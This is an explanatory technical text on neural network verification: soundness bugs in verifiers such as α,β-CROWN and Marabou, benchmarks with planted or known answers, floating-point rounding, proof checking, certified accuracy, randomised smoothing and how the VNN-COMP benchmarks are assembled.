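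Verifiers are complicated programs. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each have about 20,000 lines of code, according to *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2025). Some tools also return unsat without proving that no violation exists. SobolBox, which took part in VNN-COMP 2026, estimates the range of a network's outputs from samples and reports unsat if that range contains no violation. Its developer calls these verdicts "high-confidence but unsound" in the tool description that Ladner and colleagues reproduce.

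The competition's main safeguard is to run many verifiers on the same instance. If one finds a valid counterexample, every unsat verdict on that instance is wrong. But this safeguard can't catch a wrong unsat verdict if no verifier finds a counterexample. In 2023 Marabou, a successor to Reluplex, reported proving every property in a benchmark of vision transformers, which are image classifiers with an architecture similar to that of language models. No other verifier refuted any of the properties, but Marabou's results later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver.

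### Planted counterexamples

That case helped motivate *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024), a set of properties known to be false. The counterexample planted in each network has to be one that attacks can't find, because most verifiers start with an attack such as PGD. If the attack finds the counterexample, the verifier correctly returns sat and never runs the code that produces proofs.

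The networks are small and the data are random. Each input has 10 to 75 numbers and belongs to one of two classes. For each network, Zhou and colleagues drew 20 inputs and planted a counterexample near ten of them. To make each counterexample, they moved every value in the input up or down by 98% to 100% of ε and assigned the result to the wrong class. The other ten inputs have no planted counterexample, so developers can't assume that every property is false.

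They then trained each network to minimise the sum of two terms:

loss = max(0, s_correct − s_wrong + 0.01) + (average loss on inputs found by attacks)

The first term turns the planted inputs into real counterexamples. It reaches zero once the wrong class scores 0.01 higher than the correct one. A standard training loss would keep widening this gap, which would make the counterexamples easier for an attack to find. The second term hides the counterexamples. During training, a PGD attack repeatedly searches around all 20 inputs, and the network learns to correctly classify whatever the attack finds.

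The two terms conflict because the network has to be wrong at one point and right almost everywhere around it. Training against the latest attack often undid what the network had learned from earlier ones, so Zhou and colleagues kept the attack's results from the last 300 rounds and trained on them together. On four test networks, training on the latest round alone hid none of the planted counterexamples, while training on 300 rounds hid an average of 5.8 to 10 out of 10.

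After training, Zhou and colleagues ran much stronger attacks on the networks, using AutoAttack and PGD from 1,000 starting points for 5,000 steps each, and discarded every planted counterexample that an attack could find. Of the 260 they had planted across 26 networks, 206 remained. These occupy tiny regions of the input space. On the two networks where they measured this, a change of less than 0.001 per value was enough on average to reach an input that the network classifies correctly. For comparison, ε was 0.5 for one network and 0.2 for the other.

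Three verifiers claimed to have proved properties that were false:

| Verifier | Networks | Hidden counterexamples | False proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on ReLUs | 2 with average pooling | 10 | 10 |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on inputs | the same 2 | 10 | 7 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on ReLUs | the same 2 | 10 | 10 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on inputs | the same 2 | 10 | 4 |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 1 with tanh | 10 | 10 |
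| Marabou, 2023 version | 2 vision transformers | 20 | 19 |

PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou gave no false proofs, but neither could handle the vision transformers.

The errors in α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both came from a bug in auto_LiRPA, the library they use to compute bounds. The bug affected average-pooling layers, which slide a window across an image and replace the values inside it with their average. The library treated the window as always moving by exactly its own width, so when a network used a different step, it returned wrong bounds without a warning. Because both verifiers shared the bug, comparing them with each other could not have exposed it. The library's developers fixed it after receiving the test cases. Marabou's developers suspect that its false proofs come from its connection to part of the solver Gurobi, but the exact cause remains unknown.

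Passing this test is only weak evidence that a verifier is sound. Zhou and colleagues also put deliberate bugs into α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT to see how large a bug had to be for the benchmark to reveal it. On four networks, they had to shrink the bounds by 26% to 50% to get the first false proof. When they made the verifiers discard randomly chosen cases during branch and bound, they had to discard 38% to 45% of the cases. Smaller bugs probably go undetected because the properties are hard and the verifier runs out of time before it produces a false proof. The 2026 competition used its own smaller version of the benchmark, with two networks and 60 instances.

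### Networks with known answers

Each of the 100 instances in SAT ReLU, a verification benchmark by Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester, encodes a 3-SAT formula as a network. The correct answer for each instance follows from whether its formula can be satisfied, meaning that some assignment of true and false to its variables makes it true. Manino generated 50 formulas that can be satisfied and 50 that cannot, with up to 100 variables each.

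In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) explain how to generate such formulas for a similar set. For a satisfiable formula, they choose the solution first, then add random clauses that it satisfies. For an unsatisfiable one, they start with the contradictory clauses "a" and "not a" and repeatedly replace a clause with two longer ones that together mean the same thing. For example, "a" becomes "a or b" and "a or not b". Doing the same to "not a" gives four clauses that still cannot all be true.

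The network uses the same trick as the proof that verification is NP-complete, with one ReLU for each clause. For these four clauses, its first output is

y₁ = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b) − ReLU(b − a) − ReLU(a − b) − ReLU(a + b − 1)

If a and b are each 0 or 1, one clause is always false and y₁ is 0. But a = b = 0.5 gives y₁ = 1, so a second output applies the condition from the previous section that excludes fractions:

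y₂ = a − ReLU(2a − 1) + b − ReLU(2b − 1)

The query is whether some input gives y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0, so the correct verdict is sat if the formula has a solution and unsat otherwise. SAT ReLU can therefore expose both incorrect sat and incorrect unsat verdicts, but only on networks with a single layer of ReLUs, and it could not have revealed the bug in average pooling.

Other constructions cover more types of network. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) describes networks whose robustness follows from their design. In one design, pairs of ReLUs receive the same number s plus different constants b and c, with b > c. The difference ReLU(s + b) − ReLU(s + c) can never be negative, because ReLU never decreases. A verifier that bounds the two ReLUs separately doesn't take this into account and may have to split the problem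 many times to establish it.

Troxell and colleagues ran five verifiers on 225 such instances, all of them robust, and several verifiers wrongly returned sat on some of them. Most of these errors came from numerical tolerances. For example, several verifiers failed when ε was 99.9% of the largest radius at which the network is robust. In a separate test with ε above that radius, they found a more serious bug, which the developers have since fixed. A popular verifier mishandled output conditions joined by "or" and returned unsat for false properties. A mixed-integer solver computed the radius, so the answers treated as correct in these two tests depend on that solver's arithmetic.

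### Rounding error

A verifier without bugs can still be wrong about the network in a product, because most proofs leave out the floating-point rounding described in the first section.

Rounding can break even simple properties. SoftSign, a function that some networks use in place of the ReLU, computes x/(|x| + 1) and never decreases as x rises. But Manino and colleagues show that its 32-bit version can decrease. At x = 15 it gives 0.9375, and at x ≈ 15.00000286 it gives about 0.93749994. For the second input, adding 1 gives a denominator just above 16, where floating-point numbers are twice as far apart as they are just below 16, and the denominator is rounded up by enough to lower the result.

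The error can also be large, as with the sum 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ in the first section. Suppose that x lies between 0.5 and 1 and the last layer of a network computes

y = x + 2²⁴ − 2²⁴

Suppose a network computes y by adding a large number to x and then subtracting the same number. With real numbers y equals x, so a verifier can prove that y ≥ 0.5 whenever x ≥ 0.5, but in single precision y can come out as 0. If the program instead subtracts the large numbers from each other before adding x, y equals x again. ONNX files don't fix the order of such additions, so the same file can give different outputs on different machines.

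In 2020, Jia and Rinard's *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* showed that this matters for ordinary trained networks. They found inputs on which a running network broke robustness properties that a complete verifier had proved. A year later, in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori and colleagues used numbers of very different sizes, much as in the example above, to build networks that a complete verifier wrongly reported as robust. Tiny changes to the weights defeated this trick, but Zombori and colleagues expected others to be possible.

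To account for rounding error, a verifier can round every lower limit down and every upper limit up, so that its bounds always contain the exact result. Szász and colleagues argued in 2025 that this is not enough, because the deployed network doesn't produce the exact result either. They built networks that behave differently depending on the precision and order of a machine's additions, and every verifier they tested was vulnerable to them. The number types in VNN-LIB 2.0 let a query specify the precision, but not the order.

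These networks were designed to cause problems, and rounding seems to matter much less in ordinary ones. Manino and colleagues took 208 properties from the 2022 competition for which verifiers had found counterexamples, translated the networks into C code, and reran the counterexamples. For 206 properties, at least one counterexample still worked. This is reassuring about sat verdicts, but it doesn't test unsat verdicts, which a single overlooked counterexample would make wrong.

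### Verifying the code

One way to account for rounding is to verify the program that runs the network. Software verifiers already do this for ordinary programs and can reason about the exact behaviour of floating-point numbers. Manino and colleagues tested eight of them on NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a set of 912 C programs that range from single functions such as SoftSign to whole networks with up to 170,000 parameters. The stated property holds in 450 of the programs and fails in the other 462. For functions of one number, the researchers established the correct answer by trying every possible 32-bit input.

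Each verifier had 15 minutes per program:

| Software verifier | Correct | Safe program reported as unsafe | Unsafe program reported as safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 0 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 0 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 0 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 0 | 10 |
| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 | 0 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 | 0 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 0 |

On average, the verifiers gave correct verdicts on 11% of the programs, wrong verdicts on 3%, and no verdict on the rest. PeSCo's ten errors are the dangerous kind, and all occurred on the collection's own set of SAT ReLU networks. ESBMC made no errors but solved only 16 of those 96 networks, none with more than eight variables.

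Many of the false alarms involved functions such as the exponential, which C programs take from a standard library. The C language doesn't specify exactly how these functions round, so a verifier has to assume a result or return no verdict. When Manino and colleagues supplied the code of one such library, nearly all the wrong verdicts of CBMC and Pinaka on the affected programs disappeared, with almost no loss of correct ones. Other verifiers did worse with the extra code.

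Publishing programs with known answers has helped developers improve their verifiers. Using the first version of NeuroCodeBench, ESBMC's team found a previously unnoticed faulty algorithm, and the tool's wrong verdicts fell from 295 to zero. Progress since then has been uneven. The 2025 version of ESBMC solved 231 programs but got ten wrong, and the 2026 version solved 114 with no errors. These tools can currently check parts of a network but seldom a whole network.

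### How the competition validates counterexamples

Rounding also makes counterexamples harder to check. A verifier may find an input that narrowly violates the property, but the official run of the network may give a slightly different output. Earlier editions of VNN-COMP therefore allowed a small tolerance on every condition in the query, including the input limits.

That tolerance changed the property being checked. For example, the two-ReLU network with inputs between −1 and 1 satisfies y ≤ 2.0001, because y never exceeds 2. But if the inputs may exceed their limits by 0.0001, then (1.0001, 0) counts as valid and gives y = 2.0002, which violates the property. Under the old rule, one verifier could prove the property while another "refuted" it, and both could be correct.

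In 2026 the organisers removed the tolerance on inputs. As Ladner and colleagues describe, they now run each submitted input on a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks, and ignore the output that the verifier itself reported. The result falls into one of three classes:

| Input | Output in the official run | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Within the exact limits | Violates the property exactly | Correct, and proves that any unsat verdict is wrong |
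| Within the exact limits | Misses a violation by at most 10⁻⁴ | Full points, but doesn't count against unsat verdicts |
| Any other combination | | Incorrect |

In borderline cases, the middle class keeps a verifier from losing points because ONNX Runtime rounded differently, and keeps one with a valid proof from losing points because of a counterexample that only nearly works.

The drawback is that contradictory answers can still both score. In the same example, the property y ≤ 2.00005 is true, but a verifier that submits (1, 0) as a counterexample gets full points, because the output of 2 is within 10⁻⁴ of a violation. Checking every counterexample with the same software makes such results repeatable, but not necessarily correct on other systems. ONNX Runtime also rounds, so a counterexample very close to the boundary may work there and fail on the machine that runs the product, or the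 reverse. The new rule also applies only to sat verdicts. An unsat verdict still stands unless another verifier finds an exact counterexample.

### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier can make its unsat verdicts checkable by writing out a proof that a much simpler program, called a proof checker, can go through step by step. Isac, Barrett and colleagues introduced a method for producing such proofs in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022), and Marabou uses it.

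The proof is a tree that follows the verifier's splits. For y ≤ 2.5 in the two-ReLU example, it divides the problem by the sign of z₁ and then by the sign of z₂, which gives the three cases of the hand proof. Each case must end in a contradiction. When both ReLUs are on, the conditions include

y = 2x₁, x₁ ≤ 1 and y > 2.5

Doubling the second condition gives 2x₁ ≤ 2, so y ≤ 2, which contradicts the third. The verifier only has to record which conditions to combine and what to multiply them by. Farkas's lemma, a theorem about linear inequalities, guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever such conditions contradict each other. The checker confirms that the tree starts from the right query and covers every case, and it repeats the arithmetic. If the verifier used an intermediate fact, such as h₂ ≤ 2 because z₂ ≤ 2, the checker also confirms that the fact follows from a permitted rule.

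If rounding has invalidated one of the contradictions, the check fails at that case and the user gets a warning. A slower but more precise solver can then produce a new proof of that case to replace the faulty one.

The main drawback of proofs is their size. A counterexample is always short, but a proof needs an entry for every case. There may be no general way to keep proofs short, because finding one would prove that NP equals coNP, which is a major open question in computer science and may be false. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) shortens proofs in practice by removing facts that the verifier derived but did not need. Its best method made proofs 37% to 82% smaller and cut checking time by 30% to 88%, but added 7% to 20% to verification time.

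Duong and colleagues save space differently. Their format, APTP, records only the splits and leaves out the multipliers. For the two-ReLU example, where N_1 and N_2 stand for z₁ and z₂, the central part of the proof is

```
(or (and (< N_1 0))
    (and (>= N_1 0) (< N_2 0))
    (and (>= N_1 0) (>= N_2 0)))
```

The checker rebuilds the network's equations from the ONNX file, adds the signs listed on each line, and uses a linear programming solver to confirm that no violation is possible. This works for any verifier that splits on ReLUs. Duong and colleagues adapted two verifiers to produce such proofs. Their checker, which has 800 lines of code, clearly outperformed earlier checkers on 400 problems with 16 networks, some with millions of parameters.

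The drawback is that the checker has to solve every case again and rely on the solver's answer. The solver is Gurobi, which Marabou's developers suspect of causing their unexplained false proofs, although it plays a different role there. Duong and colleagues suggest using several solvers to guard against such errors. The checker builds its own equations, so it doesn't inherit mistakes in a verifier's bounds. It could therefore have caught an error like the one in auto_LiRPA if it handled the pooling layer correctly.

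With any checker, users must trust a small program instead of a large one. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that Marabou's built-in checker is written in C++ and uses floating-point numbers, so it can make rounding errors of its own. Researchers have therefore written another version in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover, which let them prove that the checker is correct. *TorchLean* (2026) similarly uses the proof language Lean. It lets outside solvers search for a proof, and Lean then checks their results against the same description of the network that it uses to run the network.

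Even a correct checker can leave the rounding problem unsolved. The APTP proof format declares a network's inputs and outputs as real numbers, so a valid proof applies to the exact mathematical function and may not hold for the deployed program, which rounds.

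## Certified accuracy as a count of proofs over a test set

Researchers usually sum up a network's proofs as certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which they have proved local robustness. Each proof covers every point near one image, but the percentage describes only the images in the test set.

### Reading a certified accuracy

Ladner and colleagues report figures for six image classifiers. The networks share a standard design, CNN-7, which also has a version with wider layers. For each network, the verifier α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images. TinyImageNet is a reduced ImageNet with 200 classes.

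| Images and ε | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | True robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04% to 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28% to 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 35.49% to 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 34.60% to 35.92% |
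| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 27.81% to 30.17% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 28.35% to 32.36% |

The last column follows from the two before it. In the first row, α,β-CROWN proved robustness for 6,604 images and ran out of time on 658. The network's true robust accuracy is therefore between 66.04%, if it is robust on none of those 658, and 72.62%, if it is robust on all of them.

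The upper limit is correct only if the network fails on the other 2,738 images. It misclassifies 1,646 of them, so for those the unchanged photograph is already a counterexample. It classifies the remaining 1,092 correctly, so the verifier must have found a counterexample for each. Ladner and colleagues don't count refutations separately, so this number comes from subtraction and assumes that α,β-CROWN gave a definite result whenever it finished in time. Any crash or "unknown" result would raise the upper limit.

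The wide network's certified accuracy at 2/255 is almost six points lower, but the two ranges overlap, so we can't tell from the proofs which network is more robust. The same subtraction gives 1,076 refuted correct answers for the wide network, about as many as for the other network, and the wide network misclassifies fewer images. It scores lower because the verifier left more than twice as many of its images undecided. Assuming the same share of undecided images is robust for both networks, the wide one is more robust if that share exceeds about 74%. The ranges also overlap at 8/255 and on TinyImageNet.

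Certified accuracy depends partly on the verifier. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, list two results for a CIFAR-10 network by De Palma and colleagues that is 80.11% accurate. Its certified accuracy at 2/255 was 51.35% with a fast, incomplete verifier and 63.24% with a complete one. In *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification*, König, Bosman and colleagues (2024) found across 79 networks that no verifier was best on every local robustness task, so using several can also help.

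Sampling error with 10,000 images widens the ranges further by about 0.9 points at each end, giving roughly 65.1% to 73.5% for the CNN-7 at 2/255 and 59.3% to 75.5% for the wide version. This margin covers only chance differences between samples from the same source. When Recht and colleagues collected new CIFAR-10 photographs, ordinary accuracy fell by more than chance could explain. Certified accuracy could fall in the same way, even though the proofs for the original images would still hold.

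The old proofs would not cover the new photographs either, because a new photograph almost never lies within 2/255 of a test image in all 3,072 values. Anyone who wants a guarantee for it has to run the verifier again.

### Certified training

Researchers trained all six networks to be easier to verify, a practice called certified training. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the training images, while certified training uses a loss that reflects the worst case in the region around each image.

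Suppose a network classifies photographs as either cat or dog. Its margin on a photograph of a cat is the cat score minus the dog score, and a common loss is log(1 + e^(−margin)).

| Where the margin comes from | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| The photograph itself | 1.5 | 0.20 |
| The worst nearby image that PGD finds | 0.4 | 0.51 |
| The lower limit from interval bound propagation | −1 | 1.31 |

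The true worst margin is somewhere between −1 and 0.4, so

loss under attack ≤ true worst-case loss ≤ loss from the bounds

Training on the loss under attack is called adversarial training. It makes a network harder to attack but doesn't make proofs easier to find. Training on the loss from the bounds favours weights for which even simple intervals can prove robustness. MTL-IBP, the method behind all six networks, combines the two:

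w × (loss from the bounds) + (1 − w) × (loss under attack)

With w = 0.1, the loss in the example is 0.59. Raising w generally increases provable robustness and lowers accuracy. The radius usually starts at zero and grows over the run, which keeps training stable. Interval bound propagation gives the loosest limits of the methods in the section on verifiers, but Kaulen and colleagues report that it currently gives the best results in training.

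Certified training greatly reduces accuracy on ordinary images. The CNN-7 trained for 8/255 classifies 57.19% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 83.54% for the one trained for 2/255. The best ordinary network reaches 99.5%, but its design is also different, so certified training may not account for the whole gap.

Adversarial training gives much higher measured accuracy under attack. The most robust CIFAR-10 network in Bunzel's comparison is 93.6% accurate, and 75.28% accurate under attack at the same radius of 8/255. Without proofs, its true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 0% to 75.28%, while the CNN-7's is between 35.49% and 36.83%. The CNN-7 could be more robust only if the attacks on the other network missed an adversarial example on more than half of the images they failed to break. Attacks have missed many adversarial examples in the past, but an error that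 large would be unusual for a network that researchers have tested this heavily. The CNN-7 is therefore probably less robust, even though it has the stronger guarantee.

### Tuning and the reported score

Every certified training method has settings, such as w, that trade accuracy against certified accuracy. Researchers have usually reported only one or two combinations of settings per method, so a new method could look better because of more careful tuning or a different balance between the two accuracies.

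Kaulen and colleagues compared methods across whole ranges of settings. For each method, they ran an automated search with 300 trials per task and kept the settings for which neither score could improve without lowering the other. They used incomplete verifiers that needed little compute during the search and α,β-CROWN for the final scores.

The search improved several published results. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, SABR, which applies intervals to a smaller box around a point found by an attack, went from 79.24% accuracy and 62.84% certified accuracy to 81.96% and 64.11%. At 8/255, newer methods had little advantage over plain interval training, which reached 52.59% accuracy and 35.09% certified accuracy, compared with 55.29% and 34.49% for MTL-IBP. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at larger radii has stalled. They also found that retraining a network from a different random start could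 shift its scores by about half a percentage point, so smaller differences mean little.

Researchers commonly tune their settings on the same test images that they use for the final score. Kaulen and colleagues followed this practice to compare their results with earlier ones, although they call it "clearly problematic". They then repeated the CIFAR-10 search with a fifth of the training images set aside for tuning. The results were worse for every method at 2/255 and almost always worse at 8/255. If the networks also had fewer images to train on, that would explain part of the drop. But tuning on the test set is known to inflate scores, so the percentage overstates certified accuracy on new images even though each proof is valid for its own image.

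### Randomised smoothing

The largest image models are too big for the verifiers described so far. Randomised smoothing avoids this limit by treating the classifier as a black box. It makes many copies of an image with random noise added, runs the classifier on each one, and returns the most common answer. The noise changes every input value independently and has a standard deviation of σ.

Cohen and colleagues, in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), showed that this majority answer stays the same for every image within a distance of

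R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here p_A is the probability that the classifier gives the most common answer on a noisy copy, and p_B is the probability of the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. Distance means the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Because p_B is at most 1 − p_A, researchers usually use a simpler and more cautious formula:

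R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A)

The formula works because moving the image by a distance r moves the cloud of noisy copies by r. The overlap between the old and new clouds limits how far p_A can fall. In the worst case, p_A falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ), which stays above one half until r reaches R. With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, the radius R is 0.64.

Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a large network, so researchers estimate it by sampling. A tight estimate typically takes 10,000 to 100,000 runs of the network per image, according to *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026). If 9,900 of 10,000 noisy copies give the answer "cat", p_A is at least about 98.65% with 99.9% confidence, and the radius for σ = 0.5 is 1.1. Even if all 10,000 copies agree, the lower bound on p_A is only 99.93%, by the same calculation as the bound from a clean test,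 which limits the radius to 1.6.

A smoothing certificate is therefore a statistical result. At 99.9% confidence, sampling could produce a false certificate up to once in 1,000 attempts. When the vote is unanimous, reducing that chance to one in a billion shrinks the radius only from 1.6 to 1.43. The certificate also applies to the ideal vote over all possible noise. A product can use only a finite number of votes, so its answer has a small chance of differing from the ideal one.

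Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, report results for ImageNet with 10,000 noisy copies per image. Their system follows a design from *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), in which an image generator with 552 million parameters removes the noise before a classifier with 305 million parameters labels the result. The table gives certified accuracy at each radius:

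| Noise | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
| σ = 1.0 | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
| Multiscale | 75.0% | 55.8% | 41.0% | 30.8% | 25.2% |
| Dual smoothing | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

The score for σ = 0.5 is zero at radius 2.0 because no image can get a radius above 1.6 at that noise level. More noise allows larger radii but makes the images harder to recognise. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) reports that the classifier alone is 88.6% accurate without noise. The last two methods choose the noise level separately for each image. In dual smoothing, a second smoothed network chooses the level and needs its own certificate. Dual smoothing scores higher than Multiscale, an earlier method, at the three middle radii, but using σ = 0.5 for every image scores higher than both at those radii.

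All the percentages are multiples of 0.2, which suggests a sample of 500 images. If so, the sampling error is about four points either way, and some of the differences in the table may be due to chance.

These radii also allow only small changes when every value in an image changes. An image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 colour values. If they run from 0 to 1, changing each by just 0.6 of a brightness step (1/255) gives a Euclidean distance of about 1.0. Changing each by two steps, as ε = 2/255 permits, gives about 3.5. However, a radius of 1.0 allows a single value to change from 0 to 1, which ε = 2/255 does not.

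Smoothing is slow because it runs the network repeatedly. Even for small CIFAR-10 images, Sun and colleagues needed 14 seconds per image on one graphics processor, or 23 seconds with dual smoothing. Lin and colleagues replace the noisy runs with a linear approximation of the network and report speedups of up to 494 times on small devices. But their confidence bound covers only the sampling from that approximation, so if the approximation is wrong for a particular image, the certificate may be wrong too.

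Another approach is to build a network whose output cannot change quickly. If a two-class network's output f(x) changes by at most K times the distance its input moves, then its answer, the sign of f(x), cannot change within a distance of |f(x)|/K. Computing this distance takes one run of the network and involves no randomness. Multiplying the limits for the individual layers gives an upper bound on K, but this bound is usually far too high to be useful. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, keep K at 1 by using layers that preserve distances. They trained ImageNet models with one to two billion parameters and improved certified accuracy at radius 1 by up to eight points over earlier networks of this kind.

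### Failures outside the region

A common criticism of these guarantees is that networks in use fail for reasons other than tiny changes to pixel values. A moved camera or a dirty lens can produce an image far outside the certified region. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel can turn a black pixel white at the edge of an object, a change of 255 steps when ε = 2/255 allows two. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that the usual distance limits are unlikely to cover rotations and shifts.

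Researchers have responded by describing other kinds of changes to the input. Smoothing now has versions for geometric transformations, according to *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025). One of the competition's benchmarks joins a classifier of handwritten digits to a second network that slants the digits. The property requires the classifier to stay correct for a range of slants, including ones that change many pixels a lot. Other properties, such as those for safety certificates, cover an entire state space instead of starting from an example.

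These replies show that proofs can cover more than pixel noise, but each proof covers only the kind of change it models. A proof about slanted digits, for example, does not cover smudged ones. Certified accuracy still usually covers small pixel changes, and it is most relevant where an attacker can alter an image slightly but must avoid being noticed.

### Provably stable wrong answers

A network's wrong answer can also be provably robust. Cullen and colleagues describe a classifier that ignores its input and gives the same class with probability 0.75. The smoothing formula still certifies it at every input with a radius of 0.67σ. Attackers can also aim for such certificates. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) measures the strength of an attack by the radius within which smoothing certifies the wrong class.

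Certified accuracy avoids this problem on a test set because it counts only correct answers. In deployment, nobody knows the correct label, and a certificate shows only that nearby images get the same answer. It would help to know how often stable answers are wrong, but the figures for the six networks cannot show this, because the verifier refutes the property as soon as a network misclassifies a test image, without checking whether the wrong answer is stable.

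Cullen and colleagues conclude that a certificate cannot show whether someone has tampered with an image, and that having one does not in itself provide security. They are right, but a certificate is still useful against an attacker with a known limit. If an attacker can move an image by at most ε, and the image that arrives has a certified radius larger than ε, then the original image lies inside the certified region and the network would have given it the same answer. The certificate does not protect against the network's own mistakes or an attacker who can make larger changes. Cullen and colleagues also warn that attackers can use certificates to rule out places to search, and they recommend showing them only to trusted users.

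A related problem arises when the region is so large that the correct answer changes inside it. If an attacker can turn a 3 into something people read as an 8, a network that provably keeps answering "3" is wrong because it is robust. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) reports that leading robust classifiers, some of them certified, had low error at radii where the correct label may change. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends choosing radii carefully and having people check labels that become ambiguous. The problem is much less of a concern at a radius of 2/255, where the changes are very hard to see, than at 0.3, which researchers often use for handwritten digits. At 0.3, a black pixel can become noticeably grey, and verification does not establish whether the digit is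 still a 3.

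## How verification benchmarks are collected and indexed

A network's certified accuracy depends partly on the verifier used, so researchers need to know which verifiers work best on which networks. Comparing verifiers requires running them on the same proof tasks, but for years the field had no agreed set. Brix and colleagues describe dozens of papers appearing each year, many of which introduced a new method together with new benchmarks. Researchers may also have spent more time tuning their own method to those benchmarks than tuning the methods they compared it with.

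The first experimental comparison of the main verification algorithms appeared in 2017. It ran them on a single data set that combined test cases earlier researchers had released separately. A workshop in 2019 led to the annual competition VNN-COMP, which has assembled a shared collection every year since 2020.

### From five benchmarks to thirty

The first edition was a "friendly competition" with no winner. Three of its five benchmarks used classifiers of handwritten digits, one used CIFAR-10 photographs and one used ACAS Xu. Each team ran its verifier on its own computers, with 4 to 40 processors and 16 to 756 GB of memory, so nobody could compare the running times. Only one of the eight teams attempted all five benchmarks.

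In 2021 the organisers required ONNX files for networks and VNN-LIB files for properties, and they ran every verifier themselves on rented machines of equal cost. The collection grew to eight scored benchmarks that year and 12 in 2022. The largest network had 0.86 million parameters in 2020, 42 million in 2021 and 138 million in 2022. The greater variety of networks made it harder for new teams to take part. In 2022, 18 teams registered but only 11 submitted a verifier, and Brix and colleagues suspect that many felt unable to support both the file formats and so many kinds of network.

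*The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) lists 20 benchmarks, and Kaulen and colleagues list 25 for 2025. Ladner and colleagues report that the 2026 collection has 30 benchmarks, with 553 networks and 3,618 instances. A verifier that used the full time limit on every instance would run for 147.5 hours, or about six days.

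These totals make the collection look more varied than it is. Three benchmarks (MetaRoom, SAT ReLU and ReluSplitter) supply 304 of the 553 networks, and the text benchmark safeNLP supplies 1,080 instances, or 30% of the total. The network count may be slightly off, since the list includes one network for safeNLP but its proposers describe two.

### What a proposer submits

Suppose an engineer has a network that reads a pressure gauge from a photograph. The engineer wants to know whether the reading stays within one unit of the original when every brightness value may change by up to 1/255. To turn this into a verification benchmark, the engineer exports the trained network as an ONNX file and writes one VNN-LIB file for each photograph, which gives the permitted range of every input and describes the readings that would count as a failure. A list then joins the parts, with one line for each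 instance:

```
onnx/gauge.onnx, vnnlib/photo_017.vnnlib, 216
```

The last number is the time limit in seconds. Proposers set the limits, but the total for one benchmark cannot exceed six hours, or 21,600 seconds. With 100 photographs, that allows 216 seconds each. The engineer could instead submit six harder tasks with an hour each.

The cap explains some odd-looking time limits. ACAS Xu has 186 instances, so each gets 116 seconds, the largest whole number that fits within the cap. safeNLP's 1,080 instances get exactly 20 seconds each, and the 45 instances of a traffic-sign benchmark get exactly 480. Two benchmarks in the 2026 list exceed the cap. LinearizeNN, which concerns a taxiing aircraft, has 15 hours, and the power-grid benchmark has 11.5.

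The proposer also supplies a script that generates instances from a seed, a number that fixes the script's random choices. One seed might select photographs 17, 204 and 388, and another might select a different set. Teams can develop and tune their verifiers on a first set of instances, but they must fix their settings before the organisers publish the final set. Tuning a verifier to the particular photographs in the first set would therefore help little on the final one.

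The organisers encouraged such scripts in 2021 and made them compulsory in 2022. They don't prevent all tuning, because the networks usually stay the same when the properties change, so a team can still adjust its verifier to a particular network. Brix and colleagues suggest generating random networks as well. New instances would defeat the purpose of some benchmarks. The ten ACAS Xu properties, for example, come from the requirements of a particular system, and verifier developers have known them since 2017.

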